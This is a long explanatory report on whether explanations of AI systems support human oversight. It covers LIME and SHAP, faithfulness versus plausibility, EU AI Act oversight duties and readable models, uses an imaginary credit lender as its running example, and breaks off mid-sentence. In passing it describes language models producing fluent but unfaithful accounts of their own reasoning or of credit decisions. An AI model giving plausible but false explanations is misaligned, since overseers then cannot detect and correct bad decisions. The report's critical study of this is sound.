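# Whether explanations of AI systems can be trusted for oversight, and how what must be explained varies by domain and organisation

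## What an explanation of an AI system is and how overseers are meant to use it

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field, and the set of methods, concerned with explaining to people why an AI system produced an output or how the system behaves in general. MYCIN, a research program of the early 1970s that diagnosed bloodstream infections, could already list the rules that had contributed to a diagnosis. People had written those rules by hand, so a doctor could understand the list. Most current systems instead learn from data and store what they learn as thousands or billions of numbers, from which nobody can read off a reason.

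Lawmakers and companies now rely on explanations to help people oversee AI systems, which means watching a system in use with the power to correct, override or stop it. An explanation is meant to show the overseer why the system gave an output, so that they can tell when the reason is a bad one. This is reasonable, but it depends on several things that an explanation cannot supply.

### A lender and its model

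An imaginary lender uses a model to score loan applicants. The model uses about forty facts about each applicant, including income, existing debt, years in the current job, missed payments and postcode, to compute the probability that the applicant will fail to repay. If that probability is above 12 percent, the system recommends refusing the loan. A loan officer reviews the recommendation and may overrule it. The lender's developers fitted the model to records of past loans. It adds up the outputs of several hundred small decision trees, so the officer cannot follow it by reading it.

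Others besides the officer have an interest in the reason. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), an audit of machine-written credit explanations, notes that refused applicants in most jurisdictions have a right to know why they were refused, and that the financial supervisor wants to know whether the stated reason is the one that produced the decision.

An explanation tells a person why the system produced an output or how it behaves in general. Researchers agree on little else. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, propose judging an explanation by its use, its audience and what the system can reveal about itself. They imagine a self-driving car that hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the car interpreted its sensor inputs, the passenger wants to know that it was saving a life, and a court wants to know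 who is responsible for the damage. An answer for one of them is useless to the other two.

Nobody can read the lender's model directly, so the lender has to use a separate method to compute explanations after the fact, known as post-hoc explanations. According to *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026), financial institutions commonly use SHAP and LIME, which score each input for its contribution to the output. Credit analysts find these scores hard to use, so some researchers propose having a language model turn them into prose. In that study's tests, language models that were not given the scores' ranking of inputs generally produced reasons that matched it poorly. The study concludes that language models can narrate a ranking that someone can audit, but should not replace the method that computes it. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* warns that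 fluency makes narration risky, because a well-written credit rationale with no basis in the scores can be more persuasive than the correct one.

### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

An explanation's faithfulness is easy to confuse with its plausibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people.

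Suppose the lender's model gives an applicant a 19 percent chance of default. The score is high almost entirely because of the applicant's postcode, which covers a district where many earlier borrowers defaulted. With a different postcode, the same applicant would score 8 percent. The explanation on the officer's screen lists high debt relative to income and a short time in the present job. Both facts are true, and an experienced officer might give either as a reason for refusal, so the officer agrees and confirms the refusal. Yet paying off the debt would barely change the score. The explanation is plausible but unfaithful, and it hides the problem the officer needed to catch, which is that the model's score led to a refusal based on the applicant's address.

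An explanation is especially useful in the reverse case, when it is faithful but implausible. Gilpin and colleagues describe a saliency map (a picture that highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the output) that highlights the hospital's name on cancer scans. No doctor would accept that as a reason for a diagnosis, but it is an accurate account of a faulty model, and a doctor who sees it knows not to rely on the diagnosis.

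Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when a judge consults a model's prediction of reoffending, because the judge will believe the stated reasons are the real ones. The judge cannot detect the problem by inspecting the explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do that would not need the explanation.

An explanation can help users make better decisions without accurately describing what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a fictional system that highlights random content words in a text whenever the model is right, and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and perform better, even though the highlights misrepresent the basis for the model's output.

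*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. The random highlights would presumably fail this test, since they don't help anyone predict what happens when the text changes. So would the lender's explanation, because an officer who believed it would wrongly expect the score to fall once the applicant cleared the debt. The test has the real limitation that it checks a consequence of faithfulness rather than whether the explanation matches the model's internal process, but it is useful because an explanation can fail it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires more generally that any check be able to refute the explanation.

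Every explanation simplifies, so on some inputs it will differ from what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore call for faithfulness to be measured by degree, for a particular task or range of inputs. The lender's explanations might be good enough for salaried applicants with long credit histories and poor for the self-employed. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that when developers present a model as readable by design, someone has to verify that claim like any other.

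### What explanations cover and what form they take

An explanation can cover one decision or the whole model. The loan officer needs an explanation of one decision, while a supervisor who asks whether postcodes matter across all applicants needs an explanation of the model. Neither can replace the other, because postcode may have little influence on average and still decide a particular case.

Explanations also differ in form.

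| Form | What it gives the reader |
|---|---|
| Feature scores | Each input receives a number for its contribution, for example six percentage points of default risk for existing debt. |
| Counterfactuals | A statement names a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as €3,000 less debt. |
| Similar examples | The reader sees past cases that resemble the present one, such as five earlier applicants and whether they repaid. |
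| Written reasoning | A language model produces text before its answer, which the reader takes as an account of how it got there. |
| Readings of internal activity | Researchers translate the numbers inside a running model into concepts or sentences. |

An explanation in any of these forms can be plausible without being faithful. This is especially easy to overlook when a language model explains itself, because training teaches such models to write convincing text. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argued that the models' developers and evaluators had put too much weight on plausibility.

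### What an overseer needs besides an explanation

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe human oversight as deliberate work to reduce an AI system's risks by monitoring it and intervening where needed. When the job is to catch errors, they say success depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work.

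*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) similarly starts from the idea that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and derives four conditions that an overseer must meet.

Causal power means that the overseer can make a relevant difference. The loan officer has it if overruling a refusal leads to a loan. If the back office routinely reinstates the refusal, the officer has what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise a risk and see how to avert it. Self-control means being able to choose an action and carry it through, which an officer exhausted by a long queue of files may be unable to do. The last condition, fitting intentions, means wanting to do the job properly. An officer whose bonus depends on the number of files closed has a reason to review each one less carefully.

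On the account that Sterz and colleagues adopt, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. All of this comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. On this account, an organisation can also create an unpleasant arrangement by holding the officer responsible for bad refusals without giving the officer the means to prevent them.

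Explanations help with only the second condition, epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight and mark which conditions each one affects. In their list, explainability methods and clearer presentation of inputs and outputs improve only epistemic access, while training can help with all four conditions. An explanation provides only part of the epistemic access an overseer needs. The loan officer must also know which errors the model tends to make, what can be done about a doubtful case, and what follows from overruling the model.

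A perfect explanation can therefore leave the outcome unchanged. Sterz and colleagues give the example of people who must file a report after each override and may let an output stand because they fear they could not justify overriding it. An officer at the lender who suspects that the postcode is the problem but cannot prove it would be in that position.

The scheme is conceptual, and Sterz and colleagues say that parts of the mapping still need empirical research. The limited evidence suggests that the conditions interact. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment that ended with a drone crash. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash. Although the finding concerns how people felt rather than how much they knew, it counts against treating knowledge as something a designer can add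 separately from power.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran four workshops in which computer scientists and psychologists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Afterwards, participants asked for insight into the system's abilities and decision process, but also for a clear account of their own role, a meaningful part in the task, and contact with other overseers.

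### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires both interpretable output and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. The list of high-risk uses, which the civil liberties group Statewatch reprints in *Annex I*, includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud. The imaginary lender's model would therefore count as high-risk in the EU.

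Article 13 sets out the duties of the provider, which builds the system, to the deployer, which uses it. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires that deployers be able to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must describe, "where applicable", the system's technical means of providing information "relevant to explain its output".

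Article 14 turns to the overseers themselves. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the provider must enable them to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an output automatically;
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account, for example, the available interpretation tools;
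- disregard, override or reverse an output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Neither article requires an explanation of every decision or sets a standard for how faithful an explanation must be. The closest either comes to such a standard is the word "correctly", since an officer who relies on false reasons can hardly interpret a score correctly. An applicant's own right to an explanation comes from separate provisions.

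Sterz and colleagues compared the version of Article 14 that Parliament had approved with their four conditions. They found causal power, self-control and epistemic access in it, but little on intentions. They also noticed that the list includes understanding a system's output but not its input. This omission is serious for the lender, because an officer who does not know that the model receives the postcode has little reason to suspect that the postcode affects the output.

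These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, applies them from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products. It cites late technical standards and national supervisory arrangements as reasons for the delay. Systems already in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly from that date, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private lender that put its model into service in November 2027 and did not significantly change its design could remain exempt from both articles.

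According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025, updated by its research service in October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines for the Act's standards in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management. Providers therefore still have no harmonised standard that specifies what interpretable output or effective oversight means in practice.

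### The steps between an explanation and better oversight

An explanation improves the lender's decisions only if five conditions all hold, and each condition that sometimes fails reduces the share of cases that benefit. If explanations were faithful in nine cases out of ten, officers understood nine in ten of the faithful ones, and they acted better on nine in ten of those, about 73 percent of cases would benefit. The share could be lower if some explanations addressed the wrong question or last year's figures no longer held.

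1. The explanation is faithful. If the postcode drove the refusal, the postcode has to appear on the officer's screen.
2. The reader understands it. Forty signed numbers can be accurate and mean nothing to a person who does not know what they add up to.
3. The reader acts better because of it. The officer has to overturn more of the bad refusals without also overturning sound ones. Feeling satisfied is no guide, since, as Gilpin and colleagues recall, the psychologist Ellen Langer found in 1978 that people accept empty information if it merely has the form of an explanation.
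4. It answers the question that this reader has. The officer wants to know whether the refusal is sound, while the applicant may want to know what to change.
5. All of this stays true over time. The lender retrains the model, different people apply for loans, an engineer updates the explanation software, and the officer goes on reading the same kind of screen.

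## Feature scores: how they are computed and what they can get wrong

The reasons a loan officer sees for a model's decision often come from feature scores, the numbers that LIME and SHAP assign to the model's inputs, or features. Both methods calculate the scores by running the model on altered versions of the applicant's file, so nobody needs to look inside the model. The arithmetic is well understood, but people tend to think the scores measure things they don't.

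### LIME fits a simple model around one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. The method is based on the assumption that even a complicated model may behave simply near a single case, much as a curve looks straight from close up. For the lender's applicant, it would work as follows.

1. The software turns the file into a row of switches, one per feature. A switch that is on keeps the applicant's own value, and a switch that is off puts a stand-in there, such as a typical value.
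2. It makes several thousand variants of the file by turning off switches at random.
3. It runs the lender's model on every variant and records the scores.
4. It gives each variant a weight, which is larger the closer the variant is to the real file.
5. It picks a handful of features and fits a weighted linear model to the results. The coefficients of that small model are the explanation.

In text, each switch stands for a word; in images, it stands for a patch of pixels that the software can grey out. The method takes little computing time for models like the lender's. Ribeiro and colleagues explained one output of a 1,000-tree model in less than three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 variants.

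Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledged limits. Switching parts of the input on and off cannot capture every reason for an output. For example, if a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", no single patch of the picture is responsible. If the model is highly non-linear even for cases close to the applicant's, there may be no faithful linear explanation of it. They suggested measuring how well the small model fits the variants and showing that figure to the user. An officer would need this figure because a badly fitting explanation looks the same on the screen as a good one.

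Someone also has to choose how wide the neighbourhood is and how many variants to draw. Because the draws are random, two runs on the same file can give different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) was an early warning about this uncertainty, which persists. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) found LIME's scores 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeated runs than SHAP's.

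### SHAP divides a score among the features

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a method based on game theory. In the 1950s Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a team's earnings among its members when each member's contribution depends on who else is on the team. SHAP treats the features as the team and divides among them the difference between the model's score for an applicant and its average score.

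The calculation needs a value for every possible set of features. Write v(*S*) for the model's average output when the features in the set *S* have the applicant's values and the remaining ones vary as they do in some background data, for instance a sample of past applicants. With *n* features, the SHAP score of feature *j* is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

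where *N* is the set of all features. The bracket is the change in the average output when feature *j* joins the set *S*. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *j*. So the formula imagines someone revealing the applicant's details one at a time, notes how much the expected score moves when detail *j* comes up, and averages that movement over all orders.

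For example, suppose a model predicts default from income and debt alone. Its average score is 0.30. The average is 0.50 with only the applicant's income filled in, 0.20 with only the debt, and 0.60 with both.

| Order | Change when income comes in | Change when debt comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.30 to 0.50: +0.20 | 0.50 to 0.60: +0.10 |
| Debt, then income | 0.20 to 0.60: +0.40 | 0.30 to 0.20: −0.10 |
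| Average (SHAP score) | +0.30 | 0 |

The two feature scores add up to 0.30, the difference between the applicant's score and the average. Debt gets a zero because its two effects cancel. Adding debt lowers the expected score if income is not yet known and raises it by the same amount if income is known. The calculation is correct, but an officer would be wrong to conclude from the zero that debt played no part.

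Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only additive division with three properties. The scores add up to the output, an absent feature scores zero, and a feature's score doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. This proof is a good reason to prefer SHAP for dividing up a number, but none of the three properties concerns what would happen if the applicant paid off a loan.

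Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME and SHAP are closely related. Both describe the model near one case as a sum of one number per feature, and with a particular choice of weights, LIME's fitting procedure returns the SHAP scores. In the example, the fit must match 0.30 and 0.60 exactly and come as close as possible to the other two averages. It predicts 0.60 for income alone and 0.30 for debt alone, and each prediction is off by 0.10. These errors come from the interaction between income and debt, which a list with one number per feature can't represent. Other weights give different scores. For example, if the complete file has a weight of 1, each half-filled file 0.5 and the empty file 0.25, an ordinary weighted fit gives income 0.33 and debt 0.03.

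Every SHAP score is relative to the background data, which serves as a baseline. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) gives a short proof that some baseline is necessary. If a model ignores its inputs and always outputs the same nonzero number, every feature should get a score of zero. Those zeros cannot add up to the output, so scores can only account for how far an output differs from a baseline.

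The scores also depend on how the software fills in the missing features. The widely used version draws them from the background data without regard to the fixed features, so it can pair the applicant's low income with someone else's large mortgage and run the model on combinations that rarely occur. Drawing only realistic combinations avoids this, but then a feature that the model ignores can get a large score because it is correlated with one that the model uses. The computation also grows quickly with the number of features. The lender's forty features form more than a trillion sets, so software that works with any model estimates the scores from a sample of those sets.

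### What completeness and linearity rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) examines whether scores like these can show how the model behaves near the case at hand, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the predicted risk, or whether the model responds to the postcode at all. Its theorem covers every method that satisfies two conditions.

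*Completeness* means the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over the baseline data. *Linearity* means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both satisfy these properties. Integrated Gradients is a method for neural networks that adds up the model's slope along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

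Suppose a reader has a rule for turning scores into a verdict, such as "a positive score means that raising this feature raises the output". Take any two ways the model might behave around the applicant, such as rising and falling. For each behaviour, consider the rule's worst-case rate of recognising models that behave that way. The theorem shows that the two rates add up to at most 1, which is the total for a coin toss. So without further knowledge of the model, the reader cannot conclude that the scores help answer the question.

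The reason is visible with a single feature that has five equally likely levels.

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Both models give an applicant at level three an output of 0.7. With only one feature, completeness means the SHAP score equals the output minus the average, which is +0.2 in both cases. Yet moving up one level raises the output to 0.8 in model A and lowers it to 0.3 in model B. The SHAP score can also change when the model's behaviour near level three stays the same. If model A's output at level one changes from 0.2 to 0.7, the average rises to 0.6 and the SHAP score at level three drops to +0.1. The score compares the applicant with everyone in the background data, but the applicant wants to know how moving up one level would change the output.

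The theorem requires a model class rich enough to include models that behave differently inside and outside the neighbourhood. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. Linear models don't, and most methods recover their behaviour correctly.

Bilodeau and colleagues looked at average cases as well as worst cases. In one very simple family of curves with a single random coefficient, the sign of a complete and linear score was wrong about the direction of the slope at least a quarter of the time. They also tested the methods on five standard tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten neural networks and picked 20 test cases. They moved one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range in either direction and watched the output, which gave them the true answer to compare with the scores. SHAP and Integrated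 Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On images, every method was near chance. On tables, LIME and plain gradients (the model's slope at the case itself) did much better on some tasks and no better than guessing on others, and the researchers had no way to know beforehand which method would work on which task.

These were neural networks, but the lender's model is made of trees. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025, last revised November 2026) covers trees. Günther and colleagues start from what the reader already knows about the kind of model in use. The prediction rules out some models of that kind, and they call an explanation informative if it further narrows down how the model might treat other cases. SHAP scores are informative in this sense for shallow decision trees, but not for trees of unlimited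 depth. The lender's several hundred small trees are equivalent to one very deep tree, so the result for shallow trees may not apply. Günther and colleagues suggest giving readers extra information, such as a limit on how sharply the model can react to small changes, which can make the explanation informative again.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend something more direct: decide exactly what you want to know, then run the model on changed inputs until you know it. To find out whether a feature has any effect, vary it at random within the range of interest and see whether the output moves. If the model's slope never exceeds *L*, the range has width δ, and only effects of at least ε count, then *n* runs will detect a real effect with a probability of

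$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

and will never report an effect that isn't there. With a slope of at most 1, a range of 5 percent and an effect of 1 percent, five runs give a 92 percent chance of detection. The cost climbs steeply when features can act together. For ten features under the same conditions, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 runs for better than 90 percent.

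The formula does not strictly apply to the lender's model, because decision trees make the score jump. But an officer who suspects that the postcode affected an applicant's score can change the postcode, keep the rest of the file as it is and run the model again. If the score falls from 19 percent to 8, the postcode affects this applicant's score, regardless of any theorem about SHAP. To run this test, the officer needs access to the model and has to think of the question.

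### Robustness against useful advice

Many researchers want explanations to be robust, meaning that a tiny difference between two applicants should not produce a completely different explanation. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that an explanation that varies arbitrarily between similar cases is worse than none, because it gives a false impression of transparency. However, robustness can conflict with another requirement.

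Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, studied recourse, a change within a person's power that would get them a better decision. They call an attribution method useful for recourse if its scores point in a helpful direction whenever one exists. They proved that for some continuous models, no attribution method can be both robust and useful in this sense.

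Their simplest illustration is a model that takes one input, *x*, and outputs *x*². Suppose a person wants the output to rise by at least 0.5 and can change *x* by at most 1. Anyone above 0.25 has to move right, anyone below −0.25 has to move left, and anyone in between can move either way. If the sign of a number tells people which way to move, useful advice has to be negative on the left, positive on the right and never zero, because zero gives no direction. But a number that changes gradually from negative to positive has to pass through zero, so the advice either jumps at some point or gives somebody in the middle no direction.

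One of the researchers had tried to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card and never learned why the system refused it. They built an imitation of such a check, which accepts a portrait if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. For one rejected picture, every method they tried, including LIME and SHAP, produced a flat map of feature scores that didn't show any useful change, although a darker background would have been enough to get the picture accepted.

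The conflict does not arise for linear models, but Fokkema and colleagues expect it in most models used in practice. They would give up robustness first, because recourse is meant to help the person. They also suggest listing several directions instead of one. When two similar applicants get very different explanations, the method may be bad, but the applicants may also fall on either side of a line where the right advice changes. Leonelli's complaint is fair when the variation is arbitrary, but an overseer cannot tell whether it is from a single pair of explanations.

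### A zero for the feature that decides

Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang object to SHAP on different grounds in *Explainability is Not a Game*. They imagine a college with a model that predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. The model predicts 1 for every honours student. For other students, the prediction depends on their field of study and whether they come from a city. For an honours student who studies science and comes from a city, only her honours status matters, because nothing else can change the prediction while she remains an honours student.

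| Feature | SHAP score in the first model | SHAP score in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Honours student | 0 | +0.28 |
| From a city | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| Field of study | −0.50 | −0.22 |

The two models differ only in their predictions for arts students outside the honours programme, who are quite unlike her. The first model predicts 4 activities for those from outside the city and 7 for those from the city, while the second predicts 2 and 3. This difference alone moves honours status from last place to first. The zero arises, as it did for debt, because effects of opposite sign cancel.

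Marques-Silva and Huang checked every possible yes-or-no function of four yes-or-no features for several kinds of misleading score. One kind turned up in more than 99 percent of the functions and another in only 1.9 percent. None of the functions showed the extreme pattern of the college example, in which every feature that matters gets zero and every feature that doesn't gets a nonzero score. That pattern requires a slightly richer model, such as the college's, which has three fields of study.

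A defender of SHAP can answer that the scores are correct for what they measure. The first model predicts about 1.4 activities on average and 1 for the student, and the scores divide that difference among the features. Marques-Silva and Huang instead count a feature as important if it belongs to a smallest set of features that, once fixed, guarantees the prediction. Both definitions are valid, but a reader who sees a ranked list of reasons will surely expect something closer to Marques-Silva and Huang's.

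Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, argue for keeping Shapley's rule but redefining SHAP scores. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, trace the flaw to v(*S*), the value that SHAP assigns to each set of features. They replace the average output with a value based on the logical definition of an explanation, which depends on whether the set is enough to determine the prediction. In the college example, only sets that include honours status are enough. For a large model, this value is harder to compute than an average output, and much of their work goes into making the computation practical.

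### When methods disagree, and when models do

People who use these tools have noticed that the tools contradict each other. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84 percent of the data scientists said they ran into conflicting explanations in their daily work. *Seven challenges for harmonizing explainability requirements* (Chen and Storchan, 2021) mentions that internal research at JPMorgan matched published findings of low agreement between methods.

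The recent paper *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* compared the overall feature rankings that SHAP and LIME gave for one credit-risk model. Eight features appeared in both top tens, but LIME ranked owning a home first and SHAP ranked it eleventh. If a lender tells applicants the main reasons for refusal, the order matters more than the overlap, because the letter includes only the first few reasons.

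*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) partly defends methods that disagree. Different methods often compute different quantities, so their scores should be expected to differ. Disagreement is evidence of a fault only if both methods explain the same output, use the same baseline and fill in missing features in the same way. This is right, and it gives a developer a list of things to check. It helps the officer less, because the officer's screen probably doesn't mention a baseline. Agreement doesn't prove that the scores are correct either, since SHAP and Integrated Gradients both did little better than guessing in Bilodeau's experiments.

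Small decisions in preparing the data can also affect feature scores. When Patel grouped people's ages into bands, between 45 and 94 percent of cases, depending on the set-up, had a large change in the SHAP score for age while the predicted class stayed the same. The ranking of the features hardly changed, though, and the top three remained the same. So a reader of Patel's scores could have relied on the ranking much more than on the numbers.

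Models that make the same prediction can have different feature scores. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction for the same case, across 20 datasets. In 76.8 percent of the pairs, the two models differed in at least one of the three features with the highest SHAP scores, and in 8 percent they had none of the three in common. SHAP may have described both models well. If a lender chose between two such models, the reasons given to a refused applicant would depend on its choice, even though both models would have refused the loan.

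*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features with overlapping information can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. Suppose that income and rent carry nearly the same information. One training run may produce a model that relies on income, and the next an equally accurate model that relies on rent. A faithful ranking would change from one model to the next, and keeping it fixed would make it wrong about one of them. Leaving the two features unranked avoids both problems, but the ranking is then incomplete. A lender that regularly retrains its model would see the scores shift over time.

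These errors occur without anyone trying to deceive. Feature scores can also be manipulated, as Chen and Storchan warn, so an overseer who doubts a provider's good faith should not treat them as independent evidence.

### Does the heat map depend on the model?

For images, feature scores are shown as a saliency map, also called a heat map. Nobody knows what the correct map for a given picture would be, so developers long judged the maps by eye. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a test that does not need a correct map. The test replaces the network's weights, which store what it has learned, with random numbers. This erases what the network learned, so an explanation of that learning ought to change.

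The researchers randomised the network step by step until no trained weights remained, and also randomised single layers while leaving the others alone. Each time, they compared the new map with the original. In a separate test, they trained networks on data with shuffled labels, so there was nothing to learn except noise.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reports that only two of the methods passed fully. Others produced much the same maps whether or not the network had been trained. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among those that failed. Both tend to trace the outlines of objects, which looks like a sensible explanation because a person would look at the object too. A doctor shown such a map would be seeing a property of the scan rather than of the model.

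Later work complicates this verdict. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified do respond to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the images. Guided Backpropagation passed when each image contained two objects and the network was trained to rely on only one of them. In ordinary photographs with one object in the middle, almost any method will highlight that object, so the test is unlikely to detect a difference. Chaszczewicz adds that numerical comparisons sometimes detected changes that were not visible to the eye.

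The test is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image model that is meant to be easier to interpret, and the model's maps did change, so it passed. Passing shows only that a map depends on the network in some way, and the map can still be wrong about which pixels mattered.

### What the scores are good for

Defenders of feature scores can accept all of these results. Their best reply is that the scores are useful for the questions they suit, and for finding faults in a model before anyone relies on it.

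In the original LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94 percent of the test posts correctly, which most people would have accepted. But LIME's explanation for one post listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. The classifier had learned a pattern peculiar to this collection and would have failed elsewhere. In a further experiment, people without expertise improved the classifier by using LIME to find and remove such words.

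The scores did not have to be exact for this, because they only gave the developers a suspicion that could be checked by counting words and retraining. Günther and colleagues accept that their negative results may not be a big problem for debugging or exploring data, but they see a danger in safety-critical and legal settings, where people act on the explanation itself. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) also treats scores as signals to use alongside other ways of testing a model. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) supports this modest role, finding that LIME and SHAP identify the most important features in most cases but that neither gets the direction of change entirely right.

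The reply applies only to high scores. A high score for postcode is a reason to investigate, but a low score does not justify stopping, because debt and honours status both affected the outcome despite scoring zero. If a supervisor asks the lender to demonstrate that postcode has no influence, small SHAP scores will not be enough, but changing the postcodes and rerunning the model might be.

Some narrow questions have reliable answers. For a linear model with independent features, SHAP scores each feature as its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average, which anyone can verify. For a smooth model, the gradient correctly shows whether a very small change in a feature moves the output, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP can fail at this. So a simpler method may be better once the question is clear. Tests with officers are still needed to find out whether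 they then make better decisions.

### Models that people can read directly

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin gave a more radical reply in a well-known 2019 paper. She argued that for high-stakes decisions, organisations should not use post-hoc explanations, which only approximate the model, and should instead build models that people can read. Such a model is its own explanation, so the two cannot differ.

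The generalised additive model (GAM) is the usual candidate for data in tables. It gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. An officer can see the whole curve for debt, with the applicant's place on it, and so can tell models A and B apart even though their SHAP scores were identical at level three. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes models that are readable by design as often preferable for high-stakes decisions on such data. It also covers recent kinds, including one that produces the curves of a GAM in a single pass without being fitted to each dataset from scratch.

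The obvious worry is that a GAM would be less accurate than the lender's boosted trees, which are large collections of small trees. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that GAMs remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly when there is little of it, but also that boosted trees generally beat deep neural networks on such data. These findings don't settle how a GAM would compare with boosted trees. The lender can find out by fitting both to the same loan records. If the difference in accuracy is small, there seems to be little reason to use the unreadable model.

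GAMs have drawbacks besides any loss of accuracy. A plain GAM cannot represent interactions between features, such as the income and debt example, where debt lowers the score in one situation and raises it in another. Variants with extra terms for pairs of features can, but each extra term makes the model harder to read. Size is also a problem. Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out that if hundreds of features contribute significantly, no user will understand the result, even if they can see every weight. Forty curves may already be a lot for an officer with a queue of files.

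A readable model can still be wrong. *FlagGAM* (2026) presents a rule-based GAM that might suit credit screening, and warns that its rules may reflect bias or accidents of sampling and that users should not treat them as causes. When features overlap, two equally accurate readable models can still yield different reasons, so the lender gains certainty only about what its own model does. This certainty does help oversight, because the officer would have seen the postcode's effect in the very first refusal.

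A lender with forty columns of data can still choose between a readable and an unreadable model. Leonelli thinks that this choice no longer exists in many other settings, because nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree. Leonelli proposes using the language model to read the documents and leaving the reasoning to a separate probability model, which experts specify in advance and anyone can inspect. Translating the language model's output into the probability model's variables is the hard part, and Leonelli describes it as unsolved.

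## Counterfactual explanations and whether they can show that a decision was wrong

A refused applicant usually cares more about what would have led to approval than about how the model divided up the score. A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have flipped the decision, such as "with €12,000 more income, you would have got the loan". Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed such explanations in a 2017 paper, partly to help people contest automated decisions. They are easy to understand, and each one is true of the model because the software has run the model on the changed input and obtained the other decision. It is much less certain that they can show a decision was wrong.

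### Finding the smallest change

Write *x* for the applicant's file and r̂(*x*) for the default risk that the model computes from it. The lender refuses anyone above 12 percent, so the software looks for

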